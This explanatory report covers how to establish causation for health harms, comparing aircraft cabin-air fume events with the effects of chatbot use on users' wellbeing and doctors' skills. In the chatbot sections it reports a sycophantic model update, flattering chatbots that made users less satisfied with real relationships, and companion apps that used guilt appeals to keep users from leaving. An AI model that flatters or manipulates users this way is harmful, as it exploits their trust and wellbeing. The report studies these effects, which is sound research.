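The two exposed groups total 75 people, not 81. The early cases had almost ten times the normal level, a difference far too large to attribute to chance. The researchers suspect that the effect disappeared because manufacturers changed the additives in their oil. At least one such change fits the dates. Manufacturers had phased out a related organophosphate by 2015, after European rules became stricter.

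The date of the samples is another possible explanation. The unexposed controls gave blood in 2023 and 2024, so the early samples differed from theirs in age and storage as well as in exposure. The recent samples, which were closest in age to the controls' samples, gave the same result as the controls. Pooled blood plasma from about 8,000 other people also had a low level (0.8%), but the study had no unexposed individuals from the early years for comparison.

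Even if fumes caused the early results, the test can't identify the people the fumes made ill, as the couple's case shows, and it doesn't detect recent exposures. The study therefore provides some evidence that fumes once had a biological effect, but very little evidence about what is making crews ill now.

### The nocebo explanation

The nocebo explanation doesn't imply that patients are inventing their symptoms. In its 2013 paper, the Committee on Toxicity cited strong evidence that people can become severely disabled after exposures they perceive as hazardous. In 2007 it had suggested that a bad smell, discomfort, stressful work and the inability to leave an aircraft could together cause long-term illness in a small proportion of people, regardless of the chemicals' effects.

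A nocebo effect fits the variety of symptoms and the low measured doses. The strongest evidence would be cases in which people fell ill after smelling something harmless that they believed to be oil. The flight that diverted to Dublin in July 2026, after a smell from an oven reportedly sickened the crew, may be an example, although overheated ovens can also give off irritating smoke. A rise in illness after publicity about fumes, with no change in the air, would also support this explanation.

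Cases that predate the publicity are some evidence against the view that fear caused the symptoms. The military navigator who fell ill in 1977 and the pilots incapacitated near Malmö in 1999 could not have read about "aerotoxic syndrome", since the term first appeared in print in 2000. But people don't need to know the name of an illness to be frightened by fumes in an aircraft they can't leave. Better evidence would be cases where people became ill during a leak that nobody had smelled.

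Poisoning and a nocebo effect are very hard to tell apart in a single patient. Suppose a flight attendant notices a smell like dirty socks and develops a headache that clears up after landing. Both explanations predict the headache, its timing and the recovery. A blinded test, in which a doctor exposes the patient to oil fumes and clean air in random order, wouldn't work because the patient could smell the difference. It would also be unethical to give somebody a suspected poison that may already have injured them.

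The committee found no simple and reliable way to establish that a nocebo effect had caused an individual case. It treated nocebo as a plausible alternative "if toxicity seems unlikely". The diagnosis depends on the argument that doses were too low to be toxic, and it has the same weakness. If doses during severe fume events turned out to be high, much of the case for a nocebo effect in those events would disappear. Chemical and nocebo effects could also occur together, for instance if mild chemical irritation alarmed someone and the alarm then made the symptoms worse.

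The committee added that illness can be disabling whichever explanation is right, so airlines should minimise fume events that cause symptoms. Stopping leaks makes sense under either explanation, but the value of other remedies depends on the cause. A low-odour oil, for example, might prevent a nocebo effect, but if the fumes are toxic it would only make them harder to notice.

### Evidence that could have separated the explanations

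Some observations would favour one explanation over the other:

| Comparison | If the fumes are toxic | If it is a nocebo effect |
|---|---|---|
| Oil fumes and harmless smells that crews mistake for oil | More illness after oil | Similar illness after both |
| Leaks that nobody smells | Some extra illness | No extra illness |
| Fume events with different concentrations | Illness increases with the concentration | Illness increases with how alarming the event seemed |

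All three comparisons require measurements of the air during fume events, which are too rare for a small study to catch. In 2007 the committee estimated that researchers might have to monitor up to 10,000–15,000 flights for each combination of aircraft and engine. Even the automated system it suggested in 2013 would have been very expensive.

In 2007 the committee had also proposed a study that didn't require observing a fume event. Researchers would give cognitive tests to pilots who had flown different combinations of aircraft and engine, and compare those who had reported fumes with those who hadn't. They would include pilots who had left the profession within about five years, since illness might have forced some of them out. They would also have to account for some people's tendency to develop physical symptoms under stress.

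Such a study might have been manageable if the effect were large. Suppose 5% of pilots on the cleaner aircraft and 10% on the more contaminated ones did badly on the tests. About 430 pilots in each group would then give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the contaminated aircraft raised the rate only from 5% to 6%, the study would need more than 8,000 pilots in each group, which is one reason the committee recommended international collaboration.

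The committee wanted researchers to measure the air first and study health later. The government then funded four projects, on sampling equipment, cabin air, surface residues and flight data from reported oil smells. None of them tested pilots' health. The air and surface measurements came from aircraft without major fume events and were low, so they gave little reason to fund health studies. By 2013 the committee was advising that any further research should help manage the problem enough to justify its cost. In 2024 it again suggested real-time monitoring on aircraft to find out what people breathe during a fume event.

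## Testing whether an AI system causes a harm

Causation should be easier to test for AI than for cabin air, because researchers can ask people to use a chatbot for a month, or to give one up, whereas exposing flight attendants to oil fumes to see who falls ill would be unethical. The main difficulty is that people already in distress may use chatbots more, so heavy use and poor wellbeing will go together whichever causes the other.

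### Why heavy users may be worse off anyway

*Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (2026) compared people's ChatGPT conversations with their scores on a depression questionnaire. On average, mental health made up 5.7% of conversations among people who scored above a common threshold for depression, and 3.1% among everyone else. ChatGPT may have made some of these people more depressed, but depressed people also have more reason to talk about mental health.

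Distress may lead people to use a chatbot, rather than result from using it (reverse causation). Something else, such as a divorce, may cause both the distress and the heavy use (confounding). The people who end up in a study may also differ from those who don't in ways that distort the result (selection bias).

Suppose researchers follow 1,000 users of a harmless chatbot for a year. They record who was struggling before using it and who is distressed at the end.

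| | Heavy users distressed after a year | Light users distressed after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Already in difficulty | 60 of 120 (50%) | 40 of 80 (50%) |
| Not in difficulty | 8 of 80 (10%) | 72 of 720 (10%) |
| **Everyone** | **68 of 200 (34%)** | **112 of 800 (14%)** |

Overall, heavy users are 2.4 times as likely as light users to be distressed. But the association disappears when the researchers stratify, comparing heavy and light users within each row. Earlier difficulties made people more likely both to use the chatbot heavily and to be distressed a year later. Researchers who surveyed everyone only once, at the end, would have only the bottom row and could easily mistake reverse causation for harm.

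Selection could create an association even within a row. Suppose all eight distressed heavy users in the second row answer the final survey, perhaps because they blame the chatbot, but only half of the other users in that row do. The researchers would find distress in 8 of 44 heavy users (18%) and 36 of 360 light users (10%).

Real studies face the same problem. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), only 237 of 1,131 users of Character.AI, a companion chatbot service, donated their chat histories. The researchers used a statistical model to correct for differences between donors and other users, but such a correction is reliable only if its assumptions about why people donate are accurate.

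Stratifying works only for factors that researchers measured before people started using the chatbot. If the chatbot caused people's difficulties during the first few months, stratifying by those difficulties would hide the harm the researchers were looking for.

### Assigning people to use a chatbot

A randomised trial avoids these problems by randomly assigning what each person uses. With enough people, the groups will be similar at the start, even in ways that nobody measured. What the trial can show depends on what the comparison group does.

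*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known trial. Researchers at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice with personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. Loneliness fell slightly on average, but the researchers acknowledge that the season or a holiday could explain this, because no group went without a chatbot.

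An earlier experiment shows why a control group matters. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), people who talked to a companion chatbot every day for a week became less lonely, but so did the control group. On most days, the chatbot users were less lonely than the controls after their sessions, so the chatbot probably helped, but less than a before-and-after comparison would suggest.

Fang and colleagues' most worrying finding was that people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended the month lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, and socialised less. This held after the researchers adjusted for people's starting scores. But people chose how long to talk, so the finding is no stronger than one from an ordinary observational study. A bad month may have led some people to talk to ChatGPT more.

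The comparisons between groups are stronger, but they have a subtler flaw. People who had personal conversations ended up slightly lonelier than those who talked about whatever they liked, yet less dependent on the chatbot. The researchers adjusted these results for the time each person spent using the chatbot, which depended on the group, averaging 6.2 minutes a day with the expressive voice and 4.4 with text. Adjusting for something the treatment changed can undo the balance that random assignment created.

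Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested whether a chatbot's warmth affects its users. They adjusted a model's internal activity to produce five versions, from cold and formal to one that actively sought a relationship. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday. The warmer versions made no discernible difference to emotional health compared with the colder ones (0.00 standard deviations, 95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05), but people became more attached to them and were sadder when conversations ended.

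The topic of conversation had a small effect, with people who discussed emotional matters finishing 0.06 standard deviations lower in emotional health than those who discussed politics. The emotional conversations may have failed to help rather than done harm, since those people did about as well as a separate sample who had talked to the AI only once. That comparison is weaker, however, because Kirk and colleagues didn't randomly assign people between the two samples.

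Flattering chatbots may make people less satisfied with their real social interactions. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 1,364 Americans spend three weeks either discussing personal problems with a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot or using no chatbot. Those with the flattering chatbot rated their satisfaction with real social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 among those with the neutral one, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations. They spent just as much time with other people. This comparison isolates the effect of flattery, but it doesn't show whether people would be better off with no chatbot.

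Other trials have found benefits or no sign of addiction. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), students with a purpose-built wellbeing app felt a growing sense of belonging over six weeks, while the control group's stayed roughly flat. The researchers analysed everyone in their assigned group, whether or not they used the app, so that enthusiastic users wouldn't make it look better than it is. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared the companion chatbot Replika with word games. According to the summary of a 21-day trial of this kind with 183 people in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the word games were more habit-forming than the chatbot.

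In most of these trials, paid volunteers talked with a chatbot for a few minutes a day over a few weeks. The trials provide good evidence about that kind of use, but little about people who confide in a chatbot for hours every night.

### Paying people to stop

Researchers can study established users by asking a random half of them to stop. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical tasks. One group gave up AI assistants for 14 days and the other for one day, with a browser extension blocking the main services.

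Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the group that stopped using ChatGPT for two weeks. People in that group also saw other people in person more, and some reported asking friends or relatives for help they would otherwise have sought from ChatGPT. The difference in loneliness remained two weeks after the experiment ended. But stopping had no significant effect on mood or general wellbeing, and didn't change how long people worked.

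There are several reasons for caution:

- People knew which group they were in. Those who gave up AI for two weeks may have expected to feel more connected, or made a special effort to see friends.
- About 26% of the one-day group left before the final survey, but only 14% of the two-week group did. If the people who left differed between the groups, the comparison is no longer fair.
- Among those who finished, 19% of the two-week group broke the rules, compared with 8% of the one-day group. This probably made the measured effect too small.
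- The researchers took only people who would give up AI for $40 a week, which may have excluded the most dependent users.

The trial also found that heavier daily users of ChatGPT did not benefit more from stopping. This casts doubt on the idea that loneliness rises with daily use, because the heaviest users should then have benefited most. People who had held an account for longer benefited more. Part of the association that Fang and colleagues found between time and loneliness may therefore be reverse causation, although Zhao and colleagues relied on people's own estimates of their daily use.

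### Releasing a new version to some users first

AI companies can run much larger experiments by giving a new model to a random sample of users. Any later difference between those users and the rest should be due to the model, as long as people don't switch versions or influence each other. The company also needs a suitable measure of harm. OpenAI tested its sycophantic update on a small number of users before releasing it, but judged the results largely by whether those users liked it.

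A staggered release can serve as an experiment even if the company doesn't pick users at random. Suppose a chatbot update reaches Ireland in March and Scotland in June. Between February and May, the share of users who sleep badly rises from 10.0% to 11.0% in Ireland and from 10.0% to 10.6% in Scotland. Something other than the update presumably caused the rise in Scotland, so researchers would subtract those 0.6 percentage points from Ireland's 1.0-point rise and attribute the remaining 0.4 points to the update.

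This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that sleep in the two countries would have changed equally without the update. Researchers can check whether it changed equally in the months before the update. The assumption would fail if Ireland had a heatwave that spring, or if the company chose Ireland first because chatbot use there was already rising.

As with comparisons of complaints, neither kind of release can reveal a harm that the old and new versions share.

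### When a companion changes or disappears

When a company changes or withdraws a model for everyone at once, researchers can compare users before and after the change, but they have to estimate what would have happened without it.

*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) studied 19 such changes to services that people use for companionship, including OpenAI's removal of GPT-4o and Replika's removal of erotic role-play. The researchers collected about 7 million posts and comments from Reddit forums about the services, written between 90 days before each change and 14 days after it. They used software to identify language showing, for example, anxiety, stress or suicidal thoughts. To account for wider trends, they also tracked forums about films, mental health and Amazon's voice assistant Alexa.

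After an average change, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by 10%, stress by 6% and suicidal thoughts by 12%. The estimate for suicidal thoughts is uncertain, with a 95% interval from a fall of about 1% to a rise of 25%. Changes that removed something people relied on for the relationship had larger immediate effects on several measures, including expressions of suicidal thoughts and loneliness.

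The rise in distressed language may overstate the rise in distress, because upset users have more reason to post after a change and satisfied users may stay away. For most types of change, Do and colleagues also included only events with a documented negative reaction, so changes that nobody minded are missing.

Even if the changes did cause distress, that wouldn't show the companions had been harmful, because people can grieve for something that was good for them as well as for something they had become dependent on. Zhao and colleagues found that stopping ChatGPT use made people less lonely, but their participants were volunteers who used it mainly for practical tasks and knew they would get it back.

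### Doctors who lose the AI's help

The best-known evidence on skill loss also comes from a before-and-after comparison. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious areas on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that introduced such software in late 2021. The clinics used the software in only some colonoscopies, and the researchers looked at the ones done without it.

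In the three months before the clinics introduced AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 colonoscopies done without AI. The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), so chance is an unlikely explanation. However, the study had no comparison clinics without AI, and other things changed at the same time.

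Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long each inspection took. The patients were also slightly younger in the second period, and younger people have fewer adenomas. The researchers adjusted for age, but only by dividing patients into those under 60 and those 60 or older.

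The colonoscopies done with AI are a further reason for doubt. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of them, which is also below the 28.4% rate before the software was introduced. A loss of unaided skill doesn't easily explain this drop, because these doctors had the AI's help. A heavier workload or a change in patients could have lowered detection rates both with and without AI. However, the drop is small enough to be due to chance.

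The consequences for patients are unclear too. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, was practically unchanged at about six per 100 colonoscopies. But these are rare enough that the study could have missed a rise or fall of almost half in the number found.

In a letter to the journal, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggested doctors may have shifted their attention to tasks the AI doesn't do, such as checking that they have seen the whole bowel lining. They recommended that hospitals track performance with and without AI separately and schedule regular practice without it. Budzyń and colleagues replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses and called for rigorous trials. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible (Science Media Centre Spain, *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills*,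 2025). *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence that clinicians had lost skills after using AI.

A larger Norwegian trial has since found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The trial's main measure was the share of colonoscopies in which a doctor found a polyp at least 5 mm across.

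| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI clearly helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, neither group's results changed significantly between the first and last periods. But the result for experienced doctors is still compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%. The less experienced doctors also gained practice over roughly a year and a half, which could have hidden some loss of skill.

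The two studies could both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for about half their colonoscopies, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling might disappear once the AI is gone. Learning with AI may even help. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors trained with it later did better on their own, but the study had only six doctors and didn't assign them at random.

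In a stronger test, researchers would randomly assign each doctor to start with or without AI, then switch each doctor to the other condition. They would still have to allow time for any effect of the first period to wear off.

### Comparing people with themselves

In a self-controlled study, researchers compare each person with themselves at different times. Anything about the person that stays the same, such as their genes, childhood or personality, can't distort the result. Pedersen and colleagues used this approach to compare the same doctors before and after AI.

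Researchers can also apply the method to chat records. Suppose 100 people each had one mental health crisis over 50 weeks, and each used a chatbot heavily in ten of those weeks. If heavy use made no difference, about 20 of the crises would have fallen in heavy weeks. If 33 did, crises were about twice as common in heavy weeks as in the others (3.3 per week compared with 1.7).

The weakness is that people's circumstances change. Losing a job might cause both a crisis and a week of long conversations with a chatbot. The crisis might also come first and lead to the conversations. Researchers can partly check for this by looking at the week before heavy use began. If crises were already twice as common that week, the heavy use probably didn't cause the increase.

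Self-controlled studies work best for sudden harms that follow soon after exposure. They are poorly suited to detecting dependence or a gradual loss of skill, because the effects of one month's use may carry over into the next.

### Outcomes the AI can't affect

A negative control is an outcome that the AI could not plausibly affect. Suppose heavy chatbot users are more distressed than light users, and also had more car accidents before they opened their accounts. The chatbot can't have caused those accidents, so the two groups must have differed before they used it. Perhaps the heavy users drank more, which could also explain their distress.

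The patients' sex can serve as a negative control in the Polish colonoscopy study. Men made up 38.0% of patients before AI was introduced and 45.4% afterwards, a change that chance would rarely produce and that the AI can't have caused. Adenomas are more common in men, so this change should have raised the detection rate, and the researchers also adjusted for it. But it shows that the clinics were seeing a different mix of patients, who may also have differed in ways nobody recorded. The reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for 37% of patients.

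*Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* reports a similar check of whether ChatGPT was more sycophantic towards people with more symptoms of depression in conversations that had nothing to do with health. The researchers found no reliable difference, which suggests that the differences they had seen in ChatGPT's replies came from the subject of the conversation and not from a general tendency to treat depressed people differently.

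A negative control that shows no difference is only mildly reassuring, because it detects confounding only if the same factors affect both the control outcome and the harm. Using car accidents as the control outcome, for instance, might reveal that the groups differ in drinking, but not that they differ in loneliness.

### How many people a trial needs

Even a well-designed trial can miss a real effect if it is too small. Statistical power is the chance that a study will detect an effect of a given size. To have 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, a trial that compares two equal groups needs roughly this many people in each:

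n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d² = 15.7 ÷ d²

Here d is the true difference between the groups in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power.

| True difference (d) | People needed per group |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 175 |
| 0.2 | 390 |
| 0.1 | 1,600 |
| 0.05 | 6,300 |

Halving the effect a trial is meant to detect quadruples the number of people it needs. If a fifth of the participants drop out, the trial in the bottom row has to start with about 7,900 people per group.

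Even an effect as small as 0.05 standard deviations can matter across a large population. Suppose distress follows a bell curve and the most distressed 5% of people need professional help. If a chatbot raised everyone's distress by 0.05 standard deviations, about 5.5% would be above the same threshold, or roughly 5,000 extra people for every million users.

Fang and colleagues had about 330 people in each of their text and voice groups, which by this formula gave them 80% power to detect a difference of about 0.22 standard deviations. Researchers need fewer people if they adjust for each person's starting score. If starting and final scores have a correlation of 0.8, the number needed falls by 64%, from 6,300 to about 2,300 per group. This helps explain how Kirk and colleagues got such a narrow confidence interval with about 2,000 people in total.

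Small trials can also exaggerate effects. Zhao and colleagues planned their study to detect an effect of 0.3 and found one of 0.10. Given the precision they reported, any estimate smaller than about 0.09 would not have been statistically significant. If the true effect were 0.05, a significant result would have overestimated it by at least three-quarters.

### When a small average hides serious harm

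A chatbot can harm some users even when its average effect is near zero. Suppose it makes 5% of users worse by one standard deviation, improves 10% by half a standard deviation and has no effect on the rest. Averaged over all users, the harm and the benefit are each 0.05 standard deviations, so they cancel out. If a trial reported only the average effect, the chatbot would appear harmless.

Kirk and colleagues looked for people who came to like the AI less over the month while growing sadder when conversations ended, a combination they regard as a sign of dependency. For every 23 people who talked to a warmer version of the AI instead of a colder one, about one more person showed this pattern. When people also discussed emotional topics, it was one more for every 11.

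This is a warning sign, but it doesn't establish dependency. The researchers sorted everyone into one of four patterns, so people whose feelings had barely changed could land in the dependency group by chance. But such errors should affect both versions of the AI, so they don't easily explain why the pattern was more common with the warmer one.

Researchers can look for hidden harm by comparing how many people in each group cross a clinical threshold, or by checking whether scores become more spread out. They can also study subgroups that seem vulnerable, but they should choose a few in advance, since testing many makes false alarms likely.

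Trials this size are too small to detect rare harms. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, fewer than one of Fang and colleagues' 981 participants would be expected to show them in a given week, so none of these trials can establish whether chatbots cause delusions. It would also be unethical to assign people at high risk of psychosis to a chatbot that might make it worse. Self-controlled studies and staggered releases are more promising for such harms because they can use data from millions of ordinary users.

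### What chat logs can show about one person

Everything so far concerns general causation, but specific causation requires evidence about the individual person. Chat logs are unusually good evidence because they record what the chatbot wrote and when. They can show whether the user was already in distress when the conversation began, whether the chatbot encouraged a dangerous plan, and whether it suggested getting help.

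Sometimes the chat log is almost enough to show that a chatbot caused a harm. If a chatbot tells a user to take ten times the safe dose of a medicine, and the user replies that they have taken it and is in hospital an hour later, investigators don't need a trial with 6,300 people per group to conclude that the advice probably caused the harm.

Dependence and delusion are harder to trace to an AI system. A log can show that someone's beliefs became stranger over several weeks, but it can't rule out causes it doesn't record, such as arguments at home, missed medication or conversations with other chatbots. Users may also be writing fiction or testing the system, and may hide their worst thoughts from it.

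Even so, a log can greatly change the odds. In the sleeplessness example, the chance that the chatbot caused any one person's bad week was about 1%. That chance could be much higher for a user whose log shows that she tried to say goodnight several times and the chatbot kept persuading her to stay. Such a log is plausible, since *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* cites an audit in which five of six companion apps used manipulative messages, such as appeals to guilt, when users tried to leave.

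If half of the 10,000 people whom the chatbot kept awake have logs like hers, but only one in 500 of the million who slept badly for other reasons does, then 5,000 people in the first group and 2,000 in the second have such logs. The chance that the chatbot caused her sleeplessness is then 5,000/7,000, or 71%.

Nobody knows those two proportions. To find them, researchers would have to compare the logs of many people, including people the chatbot didn't harm. Without that comparison, people can easily overestimate how much a disturbing conversation proves, because they don't see the similar conversations that ended well.

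A court can reach a finding on causation even when epidemiologists have not. In most civil cases, the claimant has to show only that the harm was more likely than not due to the defendant. Scientists usually demand stronger evidence before they announce an effect, and they can wait for more data, while a court has to decide the case before it. The court can also consider medical records and the testimony of relatives, and in many places it is enough that a product contributed substantially to the harm.

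Conversely, if researchers proved that a chatbot raised the rate of some illness by 20%, the chance that it caused any one case would still be only one in six, so someone without a log linking the chatbot to their illness could lose in court.

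## Who pays for the studies and who holds the data

The organisations most willing to pay for trials and air samples usually have a stake in the results. A sponsor can usually influence the evidence without falsifying anything, by choosing the question, the comparison, the outcome to measure, the length of the study and which results to publish.

| Choice | A version that suits a chatbot company | A version that suits an airline |
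|---|---|---|
| Question | Why do some people use chatbots unwisely? | Is the air on a normal flight within safety limits? |
| Comparison | A rival chatbot | The air in offices and trains |
| Outcome | Users' satisfaction | The average concentration over a flight |
| Duration | Four weeks | Too few flights to catch a fume event |
| Publication | Release the reassuring trial and shelve the other | Settle complaints confidentially |

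Suppose a chatbot raises its users' distress by 0.05 standard deviations, and its developer pays for 20 honest trials with 100 people in each group. Each trial has about a 5% chance of detecting the effect, so about 19 of the 20 would show no statistically significant harm. The developer could truthfully claim that nearly all the research had failed to find a problem.

### The funding effect in medicine

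The best evidence on sponsorship comes from medicine, where most trials declare who paid for them. The Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) covered 75 studies that compared more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Trials sponsored by the manufacturer were 1.27 times as likely as others to find that a product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable conclusion. If 50% of other trials were favourable on each measure, about 64% of sponsored trials would have favourable results and 67% would have favourable conclusions.

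The evidence on side effects is less clear. An earlier version of the review found that sponsored studies were less likely to report harms, as *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* notes. The 2017 estimate was too imprecise to confirm this (a ratio of 1.37, 95% interval 0.64 to 2.93).

Researchers disagree about what the gap means. The sponsored trials did at least as well as the others on standard checks for bias, and Lundh and colleagues concluded that those checks miss some bias. But companies may get better results because they run expensive trials only on drugs they already expect to work. Lisa Bero argued within Cochrane in 2013 that reviewers should count industry funding as a source of bias in its own right. Jonathan Sterne replied that they should look for the flaws themselves, such as unpublished results.

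Research on artificial sweeteners supports Bero's position. *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias, Study Sponsorship* found favourable results in three of four reviews sponsored by the sweetener industry, but in only one of 23 without industry funding. Most reviews in both groups had a high risk of bias, so a standard quality score would not have revealed the difference. However, four sponsored reviews is a very small sample.

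Industry funding may influence a study's results less when another funder shares the cost. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that results favoured the sponsor in 92% of highly cited trials funded only by industry and 80% of those funded partly by industry. The difference might also arise because companies prefer to pay alone for their most promising drugs.

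Independent researchers have incentives too, since striking results are easier to publish. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* reports that in animal experiments on statins, which lower cholesterol, studies without industry money found larger benefits than studies with it. However, 18 of 19 industry-sponsored studies reached favourable conclusions, compared with 21 of 28 others. Readers should therefore check a sponsored study's data before accepting its conclusion, and shouldn't assume that an independent study is neutral.

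### The 1993 settlements over the BAe 146

Confidential settlements can keep evidence from regulators for years. In its *Agreement* (1993) with East-West Airlines and Ansett, British Aerospace agreed to pay A$750,000. The airlines had claimed that defective design let oil and other fumes into the cabins of their BAe 146s. British Aerospace admitted no liability, and the airlines gave up all present and future claims against it over fumes. All three companies had to keep even the existence of the agreement secret, but it later reached the Australian parliament.

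In a second settlement that year, Allied Signal, which made the aircraft's auxiliary power units, gave the airlines US$1.235 million in credit for parts and repairs. According to the text, a long investigation had traced a source of the smell to oil leaking from these units into the bleed air. Allied Signal denied that the units were deficient.

The two documents are strong evidence that the companies knew about oil fumes in 1993, six years before the Senate inquiry began, but neither mentions illness. The airlines wanted compensation for costs such as investigations and aircraft out of service, and a manufacturer might well pay to end a dispute about a smell without believing that the fumes had made anyone ill.

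In 2007 the Australian government told the Senate that it didn't know of any payments under the British Aerospace agreement. It also passed on reassurance from CASA, the aviation regulator, that reports of contaminated air on the BAe 146 had declined. CASA had received 90 reports between late September 2002 and early October 2006, all from one airline, National Jet Systems:

| Period | Reports |
|---|---|
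| Late September to December 2002 | 44 |
| 2003 | 24 |
| 2004 | 5 |
| 2005 | 5 |
| January to early October 2006 | 12 |

CASA had overseen modifications to the aircraft, which may have reduced the leaks. But the dates suggest the count also depended on when the airline sent in its paperwork. All 12 reports for 2006 have the same date, 3 October, two days before the count closed. The burst in 2002 began 15 days after the first meeting of a group the government had set up to monitor cabin air. The group last met in May 2003, and the number of reports fell sharply the following year.

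Companies still hold evidence that outsiders rarely see, including internal counts of fume events that exceed the public ones. The Wall Street Journal obtained confidential studies and legal depositions. Its entry for the Online Journalism Awards mentions FAA-funded research that found chemicals above occupational safety limits. This finding could weaken the argument that doses are too low to poison anyone, but the entry doesn't name the chemicals or describe the conditions, and the newspaper had an incentive to emphasise its most alarming findings because it was competing for a prize.

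### Who wrote the British review

The UK Department for Transport, which is responsible for aviation policy, commissioned the four British studies of cabin air and asked the Committee on Toxicity for its 2024 review. The department has told Parliament that the studies involved "close cooperation with airlines". Researchers need an airline's permission to sit in a cockpit, which could give airlines a say in which aircraft the researchers sample.

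The Department for Transport has also made the findings sound firmer than they were. In one answer to Parliament, it said Cranfield University's reassuring result applied only to the flight conditions during sampling. In another, it dropped that qualification and added that the Committee on Toxicity had found no evidence that fume events were making anyone ill. The committee had written in 2013 that poisoning was unlikely, but that the acute illness "might reflect a toxic effect".

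Campaigners say the 2024 review itself was not independent. Dadd (2025) makes several specific claims in *A Call for Members of the UK Parliament to Demand Answers*, and readers can check most of them against the committee's published papers.

| Claim | What the committee's papers contain |
|---|---|
| A private firm, IEH Consulting, drafted the statement | Both drafts carry the firm's name, but the final statement doesn't mention its role |
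| Officials are hiding who wrote it | The drafts name the firm but no individual authors |
| The review's scope excluded repeated low-level exposure and fume events | The question covered both long-term low-level exposure and acute exposure, but data on fume events were scarce |
| The review ignored ultrafine particles | They are not on the list of substances the committee assessed |
| The final text is almost identical to the drafts | The evidence and the main table hardly changed, but the conclusion did |

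The Committee on Toxicity changed its conclusion about cabin air substantially between drafts. In the first draft, it found "no evidence" that contaminants in cabin air were likely to be associated with ill health. When members discussed that draft in July 2023, they noted that the main concern had always been fume events and asked for clearer wording. The second draft said only that the levels of the chemicals reviewed were unlikely to cause harm, and added that information on fume events was lacking and that the committee hadn't reviewed what was making crews ill. The final version narrowed the conclusion again, to "reported" levels.

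Another edit made the Committee on Toxicity's statement more reassuring. The first draft said that carbon dioxide in cabins was above levels that some studies had linked to poorer thinking and a faster heart rate, although other studies hadn't replicated these findings. The final version says only that the levels were below those "consistently shown" to have such effects.

The wrong figure for hexanoic acid in the published table also dates from the first draft. The contractor's covering paper had the right figure, but the attached draft didn't, and members approved the calculations. This suggests that nobody recalculated the table.

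Using an outside firm is not unusual. The Committee on Mutagenicity's *COM Minutes June 2025* (2025) report that the chair announced that a consultancy called Bibra will support this sister committee, for example by writing papers. Bibra won its contract through an open tender, according to the Committee on Carcinogenicity's *July 2025 final minutes* (2025). However, disclosure rules seem to cover committees better than contractors. In the Committee on Toxicity's *Final minutes of the 14th December 2022 meeting* (2023), a member of the secretariat declares that they co-wrote a paper the committee was about to discuss. The two drafts of the cabin air statement contain no declaration of interests by IEH Consulting.

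Such a declaration would have been useful because the final statement cites a 2009 report by an institute at Cranfield University, which carried out the main British study of cabin air, and the link leads to IEH Consulting's website. Unless readers know who the drafters were, they can't rule out that someone helped to review their own work, though the citation and link don't prove that anyone did.

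### Interests on the other side

Crews' unions, their lawyers and some businesses would benefit from proof that cabin air is harmful. A union can use it to recruit members and negotiate with airlines, and an injured pilot may need it to win compensation. The Australian Senate's inquiry heard from crew members who were pursuing claims at the time. The inquiry accepted 22 of its 53 submissions in confidence and held three hearings in private. Witnesses may have needed that protection from their employers, but outsiders cannot check the confidential submissions.

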